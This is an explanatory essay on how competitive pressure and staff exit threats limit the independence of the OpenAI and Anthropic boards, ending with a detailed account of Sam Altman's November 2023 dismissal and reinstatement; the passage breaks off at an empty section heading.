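# Competitive pressure and the independence of AI company boards

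## What AI company boards can do and what makes them independent

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are two of the few companies that build the most capable AI systems. Their founders believed that the technology could do great harm and that the profit motive alone would not keep it safe, so both companies have given some power over their decisions to people who do not have to put profit first. Both also compete with each other and with Google, Meta and xAI for researchers, customers, computing power and capital. If a board delays a product or dismisses an executive for safety reasons, staff or customers may leave for a rival. A board's ability to keep prioritizing safety under that pressure depends partly on economics and partly on the law, which determines what decisions the board may make.

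### Directors and their duties

A company's board of directors is a small group that hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the budget, the largest contracts and any sale of the business. It can overrule management on any matter, but rarely does. Most directors have other jobs, meet a few times a year, and know the company mainly through papers that its managers prepare. The board acts by vote, and a single director has no authority over staff.

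Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty forbids them to serve their own interests at the expense of those they act for. Whom they act for depends on the organisation's legal form.

The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) explains that shareholders in an ordinary corporation elect the board and can enforce its duties through votes and lawsuits. Under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest, so even an ordinary board can usually spend money on safety without losing in court. Shareholders may still vote the directors out at the next election.

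A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to the organisation's stated purpose, and usually only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than its stockholders' interests. In Delaware, whose law governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, they must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

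This balancing duty gives directors wide discretion and requires very little of them. The people affected by the company's conduct cannot sue to enforce it. Stockholders can, but the business judgment rule also protects directors' balancing decisions, and the scholars whose work *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews doubt that the statute would stop a board from sacrificing everyone else's interests to those of its investors. A PBC board can therefore hold back a risky product or release it with little legal risk. Its choice depends largely on who the directors are and who can replace them.

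### Formal and effective independence

Board independence has two senses that are easy to confuse. Formal independence is a board's legal insulation from owners and managers, which depends on who appoints and removes the directors, what the directors own, and whom they owe duties to. Effective independence is a board's ability to make a decision that others oppose and have it last. A lawyer can assess formal independence from documents, but effective independence shows only when a board tries something unpopular.

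OpenAI's board had a great deal of legal power in November 2023. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors chose their own successors and had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. They dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, from venture capitalists, and from employees with valuable equity in the company. The directors gave way even though they had the legal power to stand by their decision and no court or shareholder vote had overturned it. Most of those who had dismissed Altman then left the board.

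Formal independence still has value. If Microsoft could have replaced OpenAI's directors at will, they would have had little chance of dismissing Altman. Legal insulation allows a board to make such a decision, but what happens next depends on what everyone else can do in response.

The arrangement is also very rare. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, use the term "mission guardians" for self-appointed people who may override investors for the sake of a company's mission. They found only three firms that combined such guardians with profit-seeking investors and a mission sharply at odds with those investors' interests: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Mission-minded entities also control Bosch and Patagonia, but neither has outside investors. Novo Nordisk has outside investors, but its controlling foundation's aims fit closely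 with theirs.

Fried and Reiter call guardians fully insulated if investors cannot dismiss them, and partly insulated if a supermajority of investors can. In May 2026 they classed OpenAI's guardians as fully insulated and Anthropic's as partly insulated. They think full insulation is unwise, but the distinction is useful even if they are wrong about that.

### The current rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

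OpenAI and Anthropic are both now public benefit corporations (PBCs), and each has a separate body above its board. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that the company grew out of. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company.

Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, and its prospectus disclosed much more about the company's rules. The prospectus sets out five classes of common stock. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, goes through them one by one. OpenAI is still private. It filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork For IPO* (2026), and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) mentions reports that the company is considering a 2027 listing.

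| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes directors | The OpenAI Foundation | The Trust, for four of seven seats; the co-founders' 50.1% vote decides the rest |
| What directors must weigh | On safety and security, only the mission; otherwise the three-way balance of a PBC | The three-way balance of a PBC |
| Who can block a release | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, or the company's board | The company's board; the Trust only indirectly, by changing directors |
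| Who can remove the guardians | Not the investors; the Foundation's directors choose their own successors | Before the listing, a supermajority of stockholders (Fried and Reiter); since then, founders and employees together can overrule the Trust (Mowshowitz) |

**OpenAI.** The company's present rules come largely from a settlement with two public officials. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI, a Delaware company with its headquarters in California, needed both states to let its conversion into a PBC go ahead. In October 2025, after long negotiations, Delaware's Kathleen Jennings and California's Rob Bonta agreed not to oppose it, on conditions. The main ones for the board are these:

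- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission. They may not weigh the financial interests of stockholders, or any other interest.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation. It reviews how the company develops and deploys its models, and it can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
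- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board and not on the company's, but may attend the company's board meetings as an observer. The first chair under these terms was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.
- Within a year of the conversion, at least two of the Foundation's directors, counting the committee's chair, must hold no seat on the company's board.
- The attorneys general receive advance notice of significant changes in governance.

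The mission-only rule goes well beyond what the PBC form requires. An ordinary PBC director may trade some safety for revenue, but an OpenAI director who openly did so on a safety question would break the company's charter.

The rule still leaves room for commercial pressure. Someone first has to classify a question as one of safety, and the date of a product launch is both a safety question and a business question. The mission also allows directors to consider rivals. A director who sincerely believes that humanity is better off with OpenAI at the frontier than with a more careless company there can vote for a fast release based on the mission alone.

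The condition requires only two directors to be separate, so the Foundation's other directors may also help run the company they oversee by sitting on its board. This overlap matters because *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews research on foundation-owned companies and finds it suggests that some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's management helps keep the profit motive from taking over. The Safety and Security Committee comes closest to such separation in OpenAI's structure, and its chair's observer seat gives it a source of information other than management's summaries.

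Investors cannot vote the Foundation's directors out. Fried and Reiter say OpenAI tried to curb its guardians' power in 2025 and found this difficult, because Delaware and California still regulate the nonprofit at the top. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to undo the conversion. A judge dismissed his case in May 2026 after a jury found he had filed it too late, so the 2025 arrangement stands.

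**Anthropic.** The Trust gained its majority on Anthropic's board in steps. In December 2023 it elected one of five directors, according to a company spokesperson in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The charter at the time would let it elect three of five from May 2027 or eight months after the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The Trust appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). It now elects four of seven directors through a single "Class T" share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that one of these four seats is "trickier" than the others. The Trust would lose its majority without that seat, so any special condition on it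 could decide who controls the board.

The Trust can do little besides elect directors. Its share carries no economic rights and generally no vote on other matters. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the powers in the prospectus do not let the Trust dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. A board majority that the Trust elected could dismiss him, since that is ordinary board business. Trustees who object to a release must also act through the board, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can order a halt itself. The trustees must persuade the directors they appointed, or replace them and hope that the new ones act in time.

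The Trust is meant to have five trustees, with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs it, and Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz regards the Trust as a body for good governance, not AI safety. In early 2025 trustees elected one another to one-year terms, so they were self-appointed, like OpenAI's directors.

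According to Anthropic's legal advisers, the company can sue trustees to hold them to their task, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that stockholders may well sue trustees who harm the company, but presumably won't sue trustees who allow an unsafe and profitable strategy.

The co-founders hold most of the remaining power. Seven of them own one "Class F" share through a company called Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose, although the seven together own only about 10% of the company. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four of the seven can decide how all of its votes are cast, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Buyers of the public shares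 together have at most 49.9% of the general vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and Google and Amazon receive shares without ordinary voting rights. Outside investors therefore cannot elect any director against the founders' wishes.

On paper, this protects the board strongly from owners but much less from managers, and formal independence means independence from both. Dario Amodei runs the company, and his sister Daniela Amodei is its president and chairs the board. Because the Trust controls a majority of seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and need not have an independent nominating committee. It has used that exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The board also has a safety and risk committee. At the time of the October filing, its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive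 of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both from outside management. This committee belongs to the company's own board, whereas OpenAI's belongs to the body above the company.

The least settled question is how others could remove or overrule the Trust. In May 2026 Fried and Reiter described a "kill switch", which Anthropic calls a failsafe, that let a supermajority of stockholders dismiss the guardians. Its full details were not public. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees have their own class of stock, which carries votes on certain special matters but no economic rights. How many votes they have depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

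On any matter where the founders' 50.1% counts, no supermajority can form against them. The listing therefore seems to have moved power over the Trust, or at least some of it, from investors to the people who run and staff the company. Whether that helps safety depends on the founders. They may be more devoted to the mission than any fund manager, but they are also the people the Trust is meant to check.

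Once most of the founders have left, the Class F share lapses, and the employees' special votes lapse with it. The board then divides into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, a structure companies once used to slow hostile takeovers. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company from that point.

The prospectus also warns investors that the structure may lead to choices that conflict with the company's financial interests, even over the long term, in a passage quoted by The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The warning makes it harder for stockholders to complain later that they weren't told of the risk, but it does not commit the directors to making any such choice. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a whole as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

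### Companies under founder or parent control

The other leading American developers have no comparable guardians. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose founders also hold voting control. SpaceX owns xAI (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic files for IPO*), and SpaceX's 2026 stock-market listing concentrated power in Elon Musk.

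These companies are also strongly protected from their investors. Meta resisted shareholder activists for years over the safety of children on its services, and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns. A founder with that much control could stop a dangerous release without being outvoted by investors, but nobody inside the company would have the formal power to stop him if he chose to go ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, give some of that power to people who don't manage the company, and Anthropic's trustees also don't stand to gain from the company's profits.

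## How the option to leave becomes bargaining power

A board that holds back a product still needs researchers, customers and suppliers to stay with the company. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the standard account of what people can do when they dislike an organisation's course. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for change from within, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave. The option to leave also makes voice more effective, because managers have more reason to listen to a complaint when the company needs the person complaining and that person has somewhere better to go.

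In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa argues that people who find it hard to leave have more reason to organise and press for change together, and criticises recent work that treats easy exit as the only source of power. Many AI researchers can find another job within days but find it hard to leave because they may lose valuable shares, so they would much rather change the board's mind.

### The outside option

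In bargaining theory, an outside option is what a party would get by leaving, such as a rival's job offer. Under the standard solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, two parties who can create something of value together each get their outside option plus half of the remaining surplus. If the total value is S and the outside options of A and B are a and b, then:

A's share = a + (S − a − b) / 2

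The figures in this example and the later ones are illustrative. A researcher and a company can create $20 million together. The researcher could get $8 million from a rival, and the company could get $4 million by hiring a replacement. That leaves $8 million to divide. If they split it equally, the researcher gets $12 million in total and the company gets $8 million. If the rival raises its offer to $12 million, only $4 million is left to divide, and the researcher's total rises to $14 million without anyone changing jobs.

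Economists disagree about whether an offer matters if the researcher would not accept it. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) argued that an outside option does not affect the final deal unless the bargainer would otherwise take it. The experiment supported this prediction over the usual use of Nash's formula. Under this outside-option principle, the researcher and the company split the $20 million equally by default. An $8 million offer changes nothing because the researcher already gets $10 million, but a $12 million offer forces the company to pay $12 million.

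In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller who can trade with one of two buyers, much as a researcher can work for one of two companies. The principle predicts the same prices in their model, but they also find other possible outcomes, including costly delay.

Under Nash's formula, any improvement in a rival's offer slightly weakens the company's bargaining position, whereas under the outside-option principle the offer has no effect until it is better than staying. A safety decision can make staying less valuable, and so make the rival's offer the better option even if that offer hasn't changed.

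Both theories are about dividing money, but staff can use the same leverage to demand that a board reverse its decision to delay a product for safety reasons.

### How long a delay one employee will accept

Suppose an employee's equity in the company is worth $10 million. The board delays a product, and each month of delay costs her $500,000, or 5% of the equity's original value. She stays as long as her equity is worth at least as much as a rival's offer.

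If the rival offers $8 million, the board can impose a delay of four months, after which her equity is worth exactly $8 million. If the rival offers $9.5 million, the board can impose only one month. In general:

longest delay in months = (value of equity − rival's offer) / monthly loss

The board has the same legal powers in both cases, and the whole difference comes from the rival's offer. An offer above $10 million would tempt her to leave even without a delay.

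The board can get more time by paying employees to stay. A six-month delay would reduce an employee's equity to $7 million, so the company would have to pay her another $1 million to match the $8 million offer. Doing this for 500 employees like her would cost $500 million. Loyalty can replace that payment if she would give up $1 million to work under a safety-minded board. Her equity would probably lose more value each month if rivals kept releasing products while the company waited.

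The same calculation applies to any decision that lowers the value of the equity, including dismissing a popular chief executive. Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, wrote that the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Fortune, 2023).

### Why staff may leave together

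The value of an employee's equity also depends on whether her colleagues stay. Bruegel's *The turmoil at OpenAI reveals underlying structural tensions in the AI industry* describes highly skilled employees as the scarcest resource in AI development, and a company that loses most of them may have little left to sell.

Suppose staying is worth $10 million multiplied by the share of staff who remain, and leaving is worth $6 million. An employee who expects everyone to stay will stay too. If she expects 30% of the staff to leave, staying is worth $7 million, and she still stays. At 40% she is indifferent, and above 40% she does better by leaving.

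If all the staff face these figures, the company has two stable outcomes. Everyone stays when they expect few to leave, and everyone leaves when they expect more than 40% to leave. If everyone leaves, each employee is $4 million worse off than if everyone had stayed. No employee can avoid that loss by being the only one to stay, because equity in an empty company is worth nothing.

In a bank run, depositors withdraw their money from a sound bank because they expect others to do so. *Worker Runs* (Hoffmann and Vladimirov, 2025) models a similar run among skilled workers. After joining a firm, workers learn news about its prospects and compare their expected pay with their outside options. Some may leave. Each departure makes the firm less likely to succeed, which lowers the value of everyone else's shares and bonuses, so more may follow even if they would all have been better off staying.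 The news could concern technology, demand or policy, and a board's decision to delay a product could have a similar effect.

Hoffmann and Vladimirov cite an industry study of more than 10 million workers, in which a first resignation in a team was associated with a 9% higher probability of further resignations. The association was two to three times stronger in smaller teams. These are correlations in ordinary staff turnover, so we cannot infer from them how likely an organised walkout is at an AI company.

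A delay can make a run more likely even if no employee would leave over it alone. With an outside offer of $6 million, an employee who expects all her colleagues to stay accepts a delay of up to eight months. But each month lowers the value of staying, and with it the number of expected departures that would make her leave:

| Length of delay | Value of equity if everyone stays | Expected departures above which everyone leaves |
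|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | 40% |
| 2 months | $9 million | 33% |
| 4 months | $8 million | 25% |
| 6 months | $7 million | 14% |
| 8 months | $6 million | 0% |

If the board asked each employee privately whether she would quit over a six-month delay, all of them could truthfully say no. They could still all leave if they came to expect more than one in seven of their colleagues to quit.

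The example assumes that each departure does the same damage. Zubanov and Shakina (2023) find that the relationship between turnover and performance is generally curved, because departures disrupt work but can also make room for people who suit the job better. At both retail firms they studied, the costs exceeded the benefits. At an AI company, losing a few people a project depends on might start a run well below 40%, while losing less critical staff might have little effect.

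*Financing Skilled Labor* (Vladimirov, 2021) argues that paying workers in equity makes them depend on their colleagues staying, which increases the risk that departures will spread. Vesting equity, which workers forfeit if they leave too early, reduces this effect. Hoffmann and Vladimirov give the example of a firm with 100 shares that promises 50 new shares to each of two workers. If both stay, each owns 25% of the firm. If one leaves and forfeits the shares, the other owns 33%, and so loses money only if the departure lowers the firm's value by more than a quarter. Vesting therefore helps protect a company against a few resignations, but not against a walkout that destroys most of its value.

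The firm can also guarantee some workers enough fixed pay that they will stay whatever the others do, which gives the rest less reason to worry that others will leave. Banks have stronger tools against runs, such as deposit insurance and a temporary halt to withdrawals, but Hoffmann and Vladimirov see no obvious equivalent for workers.

### How a public letter changes expectations

A public letter can move staff from everyone staying to everyone leaving, because it changes what they expect of one another. In the original example, with no delay, an employee who expects 10% of her colleagues to leave values staying at $9 million and ignores the $6 million offer. She then sees that half the staff have signed a letter promising to leave unless the board backs down. If she believes them, staying is worth only $5 million, so she signs too, which raises the count that the next employee sees. At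 OpenAI in November 2023, the number of signatories rose from about 650 to 730 of the company's 770 employees, according to The Decoder (2023).

Employees give up much less by signing the letter than by resigning, because they have promised to leave only if the board refuses. They don't have to want to leave. They would rather have $10 million in an intact company than $6 million elsewhere, and they use the letter to demand that the board preserve the first option. If the board gives way, nobody leaves, so a threat to leave can change a company's decisions without affecting its employee turnover.

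### What the board can threaten in return

The board also has an outside option, which is whatever happens to its mission if the company falls apart. Directors of an ordinary company have little reason to accept a collapse, but a safety board that thinks the company's work is dangerous may prefer one to giving way.

During the 2023 crisis, Toner said that OpenAI's collapse would be "consistent with the mission". According to The Decoder, she later explained that she had been responding to "intimidation tactics" by an OpenAI lawyer, and that the for-profit arm was not "by definition" necessary to the nonprofit's mission.

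A board can be hard to pressure if it does not much mind negotiations breaking down. In *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options*, Watson studies negotiations in which only one party can walk out, but a walkout may have value for both. If their combined payoff from a walkout is close to what they could get by agreeing, several outcomes become possible. In one, the party that can leave gets little more than its outside option, and less than it would have got if it could not leave. Staff may therefore gain little by threatening to quit if the board would be nearly as content to lose them as to reach an agreement.

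This position is strong only if the company's failure would stop the work. Suppose the directors rate the possible outcomes from 0 to 100:

| Outcome | Illustrative rating by the directors |
|---|---|
| The delay holds and staff stay | 100 |
| The company fails and its work stops | 70 |
| The board gives way | 40 |
| The staff leave and resume the work at a rival with no safety board | 20 |

If failure would stop the work, the directors would rather let the company fail than give in, so a threat to destroy it will not make them give in. But if the team can resume the work at a rival, failure is worth only 20 to the directors, and they would rather give in and keep some influence over the technology. The board's legal powers are unchanged, but its willingness to let the company fail no longer protects it from the threat.

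To resume its work, a team needs computing power and money as well as job offers, and either the right to use its earlier models and code or time to rebuild them. Rebuilding slows the work, which gives the board part of what it wanted. If the staff scatter among several companies, they may lose even more time. The directors may therefore rate failure anywhere between 20 and 70, and they can credibly accept it only if they rate it above 40.

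A team that can easily change employers can also threaten to leave unless the company slows down. According to Chatham House's *The drama at OpenAI shows that AI governance remains in the hands* (2023), Anthropic's founders were former OpenAI employees who were reportedly concerned about the pace of development and the turn towards profit. Equity pay discourages such threats, because employees who hold equity lose money when a delay lowers the company's value.

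### Credible threats and bluffs

A threat to leave is credible if the people making it would be better off joining a rival than staying after the board refuses their demand. For a collective threat, the rival must also be willing and able to hire enough of them. OpenAI's staff said in their letter that Microsoft had positions for all of them, as Windows Central's *Microsoft has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees* reported. Even a credible threat has little force if the company can easily replace those who leave.

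The rival may not want staff to accept its offer. Microsoft, for example, used OpenAI's models in its own products. According to commentary in Fortune (2023), a mass move would have required Microsoft to build a new research organisation, and it might have lost part of its investment while still owing OpenAI billions. A company in that position can gain more from making an offer than from honouring it. The threat to leave remains credible as long as staff and directors believe the company would honour the offer.

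The staff's threat to leave is a bluff if they would stay after the board refused. In the collective example, an employee who threatens to take the $6 million offer means it if she expects all her colleagues to leave, but she is bluffing if she expects them to stay, because her equity would then be worth $10 million. The staff may not know whether they are bluffing until they see how their colleagues respond to the board's refusal.

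The number of signatures is an imperfect guide to how many employees would leave, because people may sign for other reasons. Wccftech reports that some OpenAI employees felt pressure to sign, and DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* quotes a former employee who called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Both articles relay reporting by Business Insider.

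The board has to respond before it knows what the staff will do. Under the ratings above, giving way rates 40, while holding firm against a team that can move to a rival rates 100 if the staff stay and 20 if they leave. Directors who want the highest average rating should hold firm if they think the chance of a walkout is below 75%. If the company's failure would stop the work, they should hold firm however likely a walkout is, because even the worse result rates 70. A team that can move to a rival therefore makes the board's choice depend on how far it believes the threat, but does not always force the board to give way.

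## The OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman, November 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. Nearly all of the company's staff then threatened to move to Microsoft, and by Wednesday 22 November the directors had agreed to take him back. The episode is the clearest case so far of directors responsible for protecting an AI company's mission using their strongest legal power and then facing a collective threat by staff to leave. It is a less clear case of a board putting safety before profit, because the directors never said that safety was their reason.

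### The board and its complaint

The OpenAI nonprofit's board had six members that Friday morning. Three worked for the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined the board in November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

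Three directors left the board earlier in 2023, reducing it from nine members to six. Sutskever and the three outside directors therefore had a majority and could dismiss Altman, which their four votes would not have allowed on the larger board. The bylaws let a majority remove any director without warning or a formal meeting.

Sutskever described the preparations in an October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. The outside directors had asked him for evidence to support his complaints about Altman. He sent them a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would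 find a way to end the discussions.

### From the dismissal to the reinstatement

At about noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, the four directors told Altman on a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. They named Murati interim chief executive and announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no examples. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers left with him.

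Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, heard about the decision only minutes before the public did. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he remained committed to the partnership and looked forward to working with the new leadership. Fried and Reiter recount that Microsoft privately pressed hard for Altman's return, as did other investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital.

OpenAI's own executives joined the campaign. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Nonprofit Enterprise*, describe a call in which Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors, "It cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". Toner answered that "[t]he destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission." Sutskever remembered her putting it more directly. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that his answer at the time was "definitely"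 no. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) treats her remark as an open question for governance law.

On Saturday 18 November, The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but had then missed the deadline for doing so.

On Sunday 19 November, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. Murati, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wanted a new board. The directors looked for alternatives, but two technology executives reportedly turned down offers to run the company, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, refused to discuss a deal that could have merged the two companies.

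The board then replaced Murati as interim chief executive with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. In a memo to staff, the four directors called the dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Dozens of employees said they were resigning. Microsoft responded that Altman and Brockman would join it, together with colleagues from OpenAI, to lead a new AI research team.

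On Monday 20 November, employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The signatories accused the board of negotiating in bad faith and of undermining OpenAI's mission. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions.

Published counts of the signatories differ because people kept adding their names. Fried and Reiter give 700 of 770 employees, or 91%, on 20 November. Hwang and Lund give 730, or 95%, for the same day. The Decoder first reported about 650 and later 730. Press reports on 21 November gave 745, or 97%.

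Microsoft's job offer came before the staff letter, and employees knew about it when they signed. Fried and Reiter date Microsoft's statement to 19 November and Sutskever's public apology to the following morning, and the staff wrote in the letter that Microsoft had already assured them of jobs. Hwang and Lund instead place Microsoft's announcement after both the letter and the apology.

Over Tuesday 21 and Wednesday 22 November, the board reinstated Altman as chief executive, and every director except D'Angelo stepped down. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers took the third seat. Brockman also got his job back, but neither he nor Altman regained his board seat, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings.

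### What each party could lose

Employees were about to get the chance to sell some of their shares in a deal led by Thrive Capital, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The Information reported that the dismissal had put the deal at risk. Thrive was one of the investors campaigning hardest for Altman, and it went ahead with the purchase after he returned. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees in this position "superstakeholders", because the company cannot do without them and they hold a large stake in its future profits.

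Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and held 49% of OpenAI's for-profit arm, according to Fried and Reiter. Hwang and Lund cite an estimate that Microsoft could receive $92 billion in profits, after recovering its investment, before reaching OpenAI's cap on investors' returns. Microsoft also supplied much of OpenAI's computing power. Its shares fell by nearly 3% after Altman's dismissal and rose by more than 2%, to a record high, after it announced that it was hiring him. Stock-market investors apparently thought Microsoft could do well even if OpenAI's team left.

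OpenAI's smaller investors had no such alternative, and several considered writing their holdings down to zero. When they invested, OpenAI had warned them in writing to view the money "in the spirit of a donation".

Customers also began to consider other suppliers. The Information reported that more than 100 companies using OpenAI's products contacted Anthropic that week, and that others approached Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure and the Canadian developer Cohere. The reports do not show how many companies changed supplier. Cohere and another start-up, Adept, tried to recruit OpenAI's staff, and the chief executive of Salesforce offered to match their pay.

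Sutskever held equity in OpenAI, but the three outside directors who voted with him apparently owned little or none. They could lose their seats and their influence over the technology, but they would lose almost no money if OpenAI's value fell. Having so little money at stake made it easier for them to dismiss Altman, but it also gave employees with millions of dollars at stake a reason to doubt that the board would look after them.

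### Accounts from the directors and witnesses

The directors said very little in public that week, and most of what we know about their reasons came out later. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) covers a May 2024 interview in which Toner said the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. She also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She said two executives had described "psychological abuse" by Altman and had given the board screenshots to support their complaints.

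The same month, Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. They pointed to the senior safety-focused employees who had left OpenAI after Altman's return.

In March 2024, after the new board had received the results of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, OpenAI announced that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. This conclusion means that the old board did not have to dismiss him, but it leaves open whether the board had good reason to. The firm produced no written report for outsiders to check. Altman later recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings, but a person involved disputed that they had.

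The trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026 added sworn testimony. In a recording played to jurors, Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing "and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). She said he was at times deceptive with her. Toner spoke of a "pattern of behavior", according to Fortune (2026), and the jury watched parts of McCauley's deposition, in which she also described distrusting Altman. Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and regretted what he called misunderstandings, California Insider reported.

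Much of this evidence became public because it helped Musk, who runs a competing AI company and wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used the statements of Altman's former colleagues to attack his credibility. The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether Altman had misled the directors.

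OpenAI's lawyer exposed weaknesses in the board's evidence when she questioned Sutskever. One allegation in his memo concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI had released that month, needed a safety review before release. Sutskever had accepted Murati's account without asking Kwon, whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. He admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had not changed his mind about the facts but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

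### Whether safety was the reason

Press coverage at the time often presented the dismissal as a fight between a cautious board and a chief executive in a hurry to sell products. Fried and Reiter think safety worries were apparently at least part of the motive. Altman had clashed with Toner over a paper she co-wrote in October 2023, which praised Anthropic for avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release had seemed to encourage. The memo's claim about the safety review and Toner's later complaint about inaccurate safety information also suggest that safety was part of the motive.

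Hwang and Lund reject that account and blame personal conflict. They describe the directors' decision as "justified by little more than their bruised egos". They write that the directors felt excluded after Altman met investors in the Middle East, that Sutskever resented a colleague's promotion to his own level, and that the board thought Altman was turning directors against one another after Toner's paper appeared. Fried and Reiter also allow that the directors may simply have disliked Altman.

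OpenAI told employees that weekend that the dismissal did not result from "malfeasance" or from its financial, business or safety practices, according to Fortune (2023). Toner has also denied that the directors wanted to slow the company's work.

Hwang and Lund's account relies mainly on newspaper reports from 2023 and 2024 and doesn't address the accusations of dishonesty that Murati and Sutskever later repeated under oath. Those accusations make hurt pride alone a poor explanation, but they don't show that the dismissal was a safety decision either. Most plausibly, the directors thought they could not rely on what Altman told them. A part-time board depends on its chief executive for information about risks, so this matters for safety, but it matters just as much for money and everything else a board supervises.

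The directors asked staff to accept the loss of a popular leader, rather than a delayed product or a costly precaution, and would not explain their reason. Staff might have reacted less strongly to a well-explained delay, but we cannot tell from this case.

### The exit threat

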